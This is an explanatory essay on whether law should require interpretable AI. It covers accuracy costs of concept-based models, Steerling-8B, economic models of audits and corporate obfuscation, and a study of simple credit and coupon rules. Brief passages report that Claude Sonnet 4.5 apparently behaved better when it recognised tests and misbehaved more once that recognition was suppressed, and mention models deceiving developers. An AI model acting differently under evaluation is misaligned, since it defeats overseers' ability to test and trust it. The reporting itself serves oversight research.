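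On the insurance data, this version was 60.75% accurate, down from 68.68% for the original. On a public set of beer reviews, accuracy fell from 84.16% to 77.41%. The average loss was 7.34 percentage points. Kenny and Shah's tests of other versions show where the loss on the insurance data came from.

| Version | Accuracy | How often the right concept ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Original, opaque | 68.68% | – |
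| Concepts it learned itself, reading the whole description | 69.01% | 12.27% |
| Prescribed concepts, reading the whole description | 66.28% | 19.77% |
| Concepts it learned itself, one sentence at a time | 63.29% | 7.27% |
| Prescribed concepts, one sentence at a time | 60.75% | 45.90% |

Adding a layer of concepts did not reduce the model's performance when it could learn its own concepts and use the whole description. Roughly two-thirds of the drop in performance came from making it process each sentence separately, and the rest came from prescribing the concepts. However, processing sentences separately made the model much better at matching them to the right concepts. When it used the whole description, its "defensive action" score could reflect almost anything else in the text.

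A regulator would thus have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose concepts mean roughly what their labels suggest. Even the strictest version ranked the right concept first less than half the time, although the two teams of human labellers agreed only 61.2% of the time. Losing some accuracy may also serve the law's purpose, if the original model relied on facts it shouldn't use.

In a pilot with eight professional claims adjusters, the strict model's help cut the average time per case from 123 to 110 seconds, but three of the eight became slower. A pilot this small can't show much about the model's practical value.

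### Larger language models with named concepts

The largest recent attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built it at the company Guide Labs. Just before the model chooses each word, it has to express its internal state as a sum of concepts plus a remainder. The score for a word *y* is then exactly

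$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where φ is each concept's contribution and ρ is the remainder. The model has more than 33,000 named concepts, and the team used software to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with them.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models restricted to a fixed set of concepts often lose accuracy because they discard useful information that the concepts don't capture. The remainder keeps such information, but it can also undermine the explanation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) therefore proposes a design meant to ensure that changing a concept changes the whole model's answer accordingly, without the remainder absorbing the effect.

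Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% of the size of Steerling's output scores, or 89% after instruction training. Both figures include "unknown" concepts, which the model learned by itself and which have no names. These outnumber the named concepts by about three to one, so a person could read much less than 88% of the computation. The overlap between the named and unnamed parts also rose sharply during instruction training. The concept layer holds only about 4% of the parameters. The rest are in a transformer that determines which concepts are active, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand all of it.

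Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests, while two ordinary models of similar size, LLaMA3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, averaged 60.0 and 67.3. After instruction training, the gap was wider on a slightly different set of tests, where Steerling scored 33.6, LLaMA 55.4 and OLMo 51.7. We can't tell from these comparisons how much interpretability lowered Steerling's scores, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also trained much smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that it made only a small difference to how performance improved with computation. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that built Steerling.

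Steerling is also far behind the models that worry legislators most. Its training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, around 1/1,300 of the threshold in California's SB 53, and even the rivals that beat it are small models, well behind the leading ones. OpenAI's sparse models are even further behind. The researchers who built them call them extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match leading models. The researchers hope instead to use sparse models to help explain ordinary ones, by training the two together with connections that translate between them, but those results are preliminary.

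### What developers report without a legal duty

Some developers already examine their models' internals before release. Orgad and colleagues cite the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic was worried that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Its researchers suppressed internal representations linked to that recognition and found that the model misbehaved more in some cases, which ordinary testing could not easily have shown.

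Other developers have published research tools, such as Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its open Gemma 2 models. Outsiders can use it to study those models' features, but it doesn't certify that the models are safe. No one seems to have counted how many companies report on their models' internals before release.

No law required Anthropic's analysis. SB 53 had not taken effect, and the EU's code of practice still doesn't require this kind of evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave other reasons for such research in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). The main one was safety, since developers who can't look inside a model may not notice that it is deceiving them. He also expected a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires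 reasons for decisions. So a duty to explain may encourage this research indirectly by creating customers for it, even though lenders can currently meet the duty without it.

### Should the law ask for this evidence now?

Supporters of an early requirement can point to the field's weak incentives for practical work. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers can publish new methods without showing that they have any use. At a 2025 workshop on practical interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being practical enough. A legal requirement would give researchers a definite problem to solve and companies a reason to pay for the work. Lan and colleagues argue that standards become harder to introduce as a field grows, so it is better to start with imperfect ones and revise them. But they have in mind guidelines that researchers could edit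 at any time, and statutes are harder to revise.

Amodei opposed an interpretability mandate for the time being because nobody could yet specify what it should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use interpretability in their safety tests. The short history of sparse autoencoders supports his caution. If a 2024 law had made developers file a list of their models' features, they might have spent a great deal on lists that mostly changed with the random seed. Critics such as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers will ever explain large networks by working upward from small parts. If they are right, a mandate would also direct money to the wrong research.

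A legislature could reduce this risk by specifying a test but not a method. Madsen and colleagues define a good explanation partly by whether it predicts the effect of an intervention in advance, to within a stated margin. A developer might register a prediction that disabling certain components will stop its model from closing quotation marks correctly in at least 90% of new programs, while leaving its other abilities intact. An independent team with access to the model could then test the prediction. The rule would work equally well for sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing or future methods.

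Requiring a developer to register a prediction of what disabling a component will do would work only for mechanisms the developer says it has found. A developer that claims its model has no mechanism for deception has no component to disable, and so no such prediction to register.

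## When would a firm rather stay opaque?

A company may prefer not to explain its model even if it can, because an explanation that helps it find its own violations can also help a regulator find them. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) uses an economic model of one company and one regulator to examine which effect matters more, and when.

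The company uses an algorithm that may break the rules without anyone intending it to. The company chooses how explainable to make the algorithm, *x*, and how likely it is to comply, *p*. It wants to keep this total as low as possible:

$$C(x)+\Psi(x,p)+(1-p)\,m\,\eta(x)\,F$$

*C* is the cost of changing how explainable the algorithm is, including developers' time and any lost accuracy. Ψ is the cost of complying, such as internal checks, which are cheaper when the algorithm is easier to understand. The rest is the expected fine. The company pays the fine *F* only if it breaks the rules (probability 1 − *p*), the regulator audits it (*m*) and the audit detects the violation (η).

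Lambin and Raizonville define explainability as how well people can identify misconduct by the algorithm. By this definition, an inherently interpretable model would be highly explainable, but an opaque model with good records and monitoring might be too.

Suppose the regulator audits half the time and the fine is 100. In the full economic model, the company adjusts its compliance and the regulator adjusts its audit rate. The example below uses invented figures and holds both fixed.

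| | Opaque | Explainable, audits no better | Explainable, audits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of compliance | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that an audit detects a violation | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Cost of explainability | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of compliance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected fine | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

If explainability helps only the company, the total falls from 3 to 2.5 and the company invests in it. If it also helps the auditors, the total rises to 4.5 and the company stays opaque, even though the explainable algorithm would break the rules half as often. With these figures, the company prefers to stay opaque once the chance of detection passes 30%.

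Lambin and Raizonville find that the company generally invests in explainability if doing so greatly reduces its compliance costs without helping auditors much. Otherwise it makes the algorithm less explainable than it would have been without audits, which they call obfuscation. If auditors can't detect any misconduct in the algorithm as it stands, the company invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

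Raising the fine can make opacity more or less attractive. In the table it would make opacity more attractive, because the explainable company in the last column is more likely to be caught. But in an example where Lambin and Raizonville let the company choose how much to comply, a larger fine makes it comply more, so it has less to hide and more reason to invest in explainability.

### Telling the regulator how explainable a model is

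Lambin and Raizonville also ask what happens if companies must disclose how explainable their algorithms are before the regulator decides how often to audit them. If explainability doesn't help auditors, mandatory disclosure always increases both explainability and compliance. The regulator expects a company with an explainable algorithm to be more compliant and audits it less, which rewards the company for investing in explainability.

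If explainability helps auditors, the regulator may prefer to audit explainable companies, since those audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism". They find that mandatory disclosure can then reduce explainability and compliance, particularly when fines are small and explainability barely lowers compliance costs.

A regulator could avoid this by committing to audit explainable companies less. If it audited the company in the last column only 20% of the time, the expected fine would fall from 3 to 1.2 and the total to 2.7, so the company would choose explainability. But the regulator would be tempted to break that promise, because its audits work best on these companies. Lambin and Raizonville suggest the legislature could change the regulator's goals so that they don't depend on how well its audits work. It could also set a minimum standard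 of explainability, though someone would first have to define and measure it.

These results assume that the regulator wants to prevent harm and save on audits, and gives no weight to the company's profits. They also assume that audits happen before the company deploys the algorithm widely, and that the regulator has to prove misconduct and never fines an innocent company. In reality, a company might value an explainable model because the model could help it answer a false accusation.

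Lambin and Raizonville note that making companies prove their innocence would greatly strengthen their incentive to explain. The EU's product liability rules do something similar when a product is too complicated for an injured person to investigate. The published version of their paper, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), keeps the main warning that audits may encourage companies to use black boxes.

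### Can a regulator control a model it can't read?

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that banning opaque models is usually wasteful, because a regulator can get most of what it wants by checking a simple summary of a complex model.

A test of the idea used US credit-card data. A simulated lender trained boosted trees on over 500 features of more than 200,000 borrowers and approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The simulated regulator shared the lender's goal of accurate scores, but also had the goal of narrowing the gap between white and ethnic-minority applicants.

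The regulator could not interpret the trees, so it summarised them by fitting a linear regression to their scores, using only five of the features. It then told the lender what weight each of the five should have in that regression and let the lender choose everything else.

The choice of features mattered. A general explainer uses the five features that best predict repayment, such as how often a borrower has paid late. A targeted explainer uses the five that best predict whether a borrower belongs to a minority, such as their average credit limit. The table shows the results for borrowers whose data the lender had not used for training.

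| Model | Gap in approval rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no restriction | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general explainer | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted explainer | Almost 0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-feature regression, lender's choice | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Five-feature regression, regulator's choice | 1.0 point | 0.1142 |

In their introduction, Blattner and colleagues say that the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 percentage point. Their detailed results show a much larger reduction, *to* 1.0 point, when the regulator chose the model, which is nearly as good as the result with the general explainer. The stronger argument against the simple models is their error, which was 18% to 22% higher than that of the unrestricted trees, compared with about 10% higher for the trees under either explainer.

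In a second test, the regulator worried about losses in a recession. The trees under either explainer again made smaller errors in the recession than the simple models did, but this time the regulator's choice of explainer made little difference.

Blattner and colleagues also derive a condition for when a regulator should allow complex models. Let *L* be the score the lender would like to use, *R* the score the regulator would like, and *s* the few features in the summary. The regulator does better by allowing a complex model and checking the summary if

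$$\min_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[(L-R-\beta\cdot s)^2\big]<\min_\beta \mathbb{E}\big[(R-\beta\cdot s)^2\big]$$

The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the summary misses. The right side is the accuracy the regulator gives up by requiring a model that uses only those few features. A regulator who objects only to how a lender treats people with low credit limits has little to check, so a ban on complex models would do more harm than good. A ban makes more sense if the lender and regulator disagree about almost everything, or in ways that a few features can't capture.

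This is a convincing argument against requiring very small models, provided the regulator knows what it is looking for. The regulator also needs data on ethnicity, which Blattner and colleagues had to estimate from names and addresses. Their lender follows the five instructions and otherwise predicts repayment as well as it can, so we can't learn from the test how well the method would work on a lender that was trying to deceive the regulator.

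The lender also learns nothing about how its trees work. The regulator fits its regression to the scores, so the lender can pass the check without looking inside the model.

### Two companies competing for customers

In both studies, the regulator is the one who needs the information. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes this "audit transparency" from "operational transparency", which gives information to the people an algorithm evaluates. Companies may have different reasons for withholding information from customers than from regulators.

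*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) analyses two companies that sell a product such as loans and compete on price, quality and explanations. Customers like explanations, but a partial explanation suits some better than others. For example, one lender might explain its decisions well to people with short credit histories, and its rival might do better with the self-employed.

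When two companies compete, partial explanations give each some customers who prefer it for reasons other than price. As explanations become complete, both companies' explanations suit everyone, so the companies have to compete harder on price and their profits fall. For some values of the costs and preferences, a law requiring full explanations would drive both out of the market, leaving customers worse off as well.

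Without regulation, the companies may stop short of full explanations even though explaining costs them nothing. When customers choose mainly by explanation and the companies use different methods, both settle on the level

$$\xi = 1-\frac{1}{36\,\beta t}$$

where 1 is a full explanation, β is the cost of improving quality and *t* is how much customers dislike an explanation that doesn't suit them. If β*t* is 0.5, each company explains about 94%. The share rises as customers care more about explanations.

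This is a stronger argument against requiring full explanations than against requiring any explanation at all. A mandate set at the right level never led to lower total welfare than a rule that let companies opt out, though it sometimes brought no benefit. The researchers later gave advice more favourable to voluntary schemes. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers* that they recommend letting companies decide whether to explain and how much.

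Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations are free, because anyone can download tools like SHAP and LIME, and that explaining a model doesn't make it less accurate. Those assumptions are reasonable for a chart of SHAP values, but to explain its model's internal mechanism, a company would have to pay for a research project. The economic model also leaves out the risk that a competitor will copy the company's methods, a common reason for choosing secrecy over a patent.

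### What a simple rule costs

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimated how much profit a company would lose by using a one-sentence rule to choose which customers get a coupon. The data came from an electronics retailer that mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers before December 2003. Since the other half received nothing, Zhang could estimate how much profit the retailer would have made under different rules.

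The best three-clause rule sent coupons to people who had bought a lot at Christmas in the past two years but had not spent a lot in spring, and to people who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. It would have earned $2.80 per customer, compared with $3.03 for the best neural network and $2.42 for mailing everyone. Using a policy that can be explained in a sentence would therefore have cost the firm 23 cents per customer, or 7.5% of profit.

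That loss may be smaller than it looks. Once the rule had about three clauses, Zhang could not statistically distinguish its profit from the network's. But this was one promotion, and Zhang suggests that simple rules did well partly because customers responded similarly to the coupon. A complex model should do better where responses differ more.

Zhang also compares the loss with the risk of a fine under the GDPR. For a company with 10 million customers, a loss of 23 cents per customer comes to $2.3 million for one month's promotion. If a violation carries a fine of about $20 million and the company sees a 10% chance of enforcement, the expected fine is $2 million, so the company might rationally take the risk. If it ran a similar promotion every month, it would lose $27.6 million a year by complying, more than the whole fine.

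This comparison probably overstates what European law requires. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a company could probably explain its decisions without replacing its neural network, and the GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't cover a decision as minor as a $10 coupon. The 23 cents is better read as the cost of a stricter law requiring the decision rule itself to be simple.

In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang said that regulators tend to pursue large companies, so a small one may find it cheaper to risk a fine than to comply. Zhang also warned that simple rules are not always fairer, because a complex model can sometimes reduce discrimination by making finer distinctions.

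### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

Lambin and Raizonville start from the view that the best-performing algorithms are often the least explainable. Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones once developers prepare the data well. Rudin's evidence includes the COMPAS and electrical-grid examples.

The credit-card data that Blattner and colleagues used to argue against simple models gives Rudin some support. They also compared several standard methods, apparently using all 518 features. Among other things, they measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted. Boosted trees scored 0.867, logistic regression scored 0.863, and even a commercial credit score alone reached 0.843.

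About 85% of the accuracy that the lender's five-feature model lost relative to the trees came from using fewer features, and only about 15% came from replacing the trees with a regression. An ordinary linear regression had an average squared error of 0.0959, compared with 0.0934 for the trees and 0.1103 for the five-feature model.

A regression with 518 features is not simple. Because its features overlap, it could easily raise someone's credit score for owing more money, as Equifax's unconstrained network did. But a lender could use a number of features between five and 518, such as 30 with monotonic constraints. Blattner and colleagues did not test a model like that.

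Zhang's results support another part of Rudin's argument, that developers should build an interpretable model directly instead of using one to explain a black box. The three-clause rule that Zhang derived by simplifying the neural network earned $2.59 per customer, 21 cents less than the rule fitted directly to the data. The simplified rule copied some of the network's mistakes.

The evidence for Rudin's claim is much weaker for data other than tables of named features. Kenny and Shah's language model became less accurate when it had to use prescribed concepts, and nobody has built an inherently interpretable model that matches the leading chatbots.

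Even where Rudin is right, companies may stay opaque. In the last column of the audit example, if the explainable algorithm cost nothing to build and lost no accuracy, its total would still be 3.5, compared with 3 for the opaque one. The company would stay opaque to avoid the auditors, so better interpretable models would not change its choice.

### What the economic models leave out

Lambin and Raizonville use a single number for explainability, so whatever the company learns about its algorithm may also become easier for the regulator to learn. A real company can often keep what it learns from the regulator by studying its model's internals, fixing the problems it finds and submitting only a surface description. That would put it in the middle column of the table, where it has good reason to invest. The company would understand its model better, but the public would have to rely on the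 company's own account of that.

None of these economic models includes a company that manipulates its explanations, although Slack and others have shown how to do it. In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, customers value a misleading explanation as much as a faithful one because they can't tell the difference. A company with such customers could gain by making its explanations more appealing without making them more accurate.

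Both audit models also apply only when people know what kind of harm to look for. Blattner and colleagues' regulator knows in advance that it cares about minority approvals or recession losses, and can design its summary accordingly. Mechanistic interpretability might be most valuable when neither side knows what is wrong, as when a model has learned to behave differently during tests. Such discoveries are hard to value in advance, so a company comparing costs may leave them out too.

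There doesn't seem to be any direct evidence yet on whether audits have led companies to make their models less explainable. The closest evidence is that employers have published few bias audits under New York City's hiring law. But employers there may have avoided the audit by describing their tools differently, without changing the models.

A company may also avoid studying its model because a court could later order it to hand over whatever it found, although the EU's product liability rules limit the advantage of not looking.
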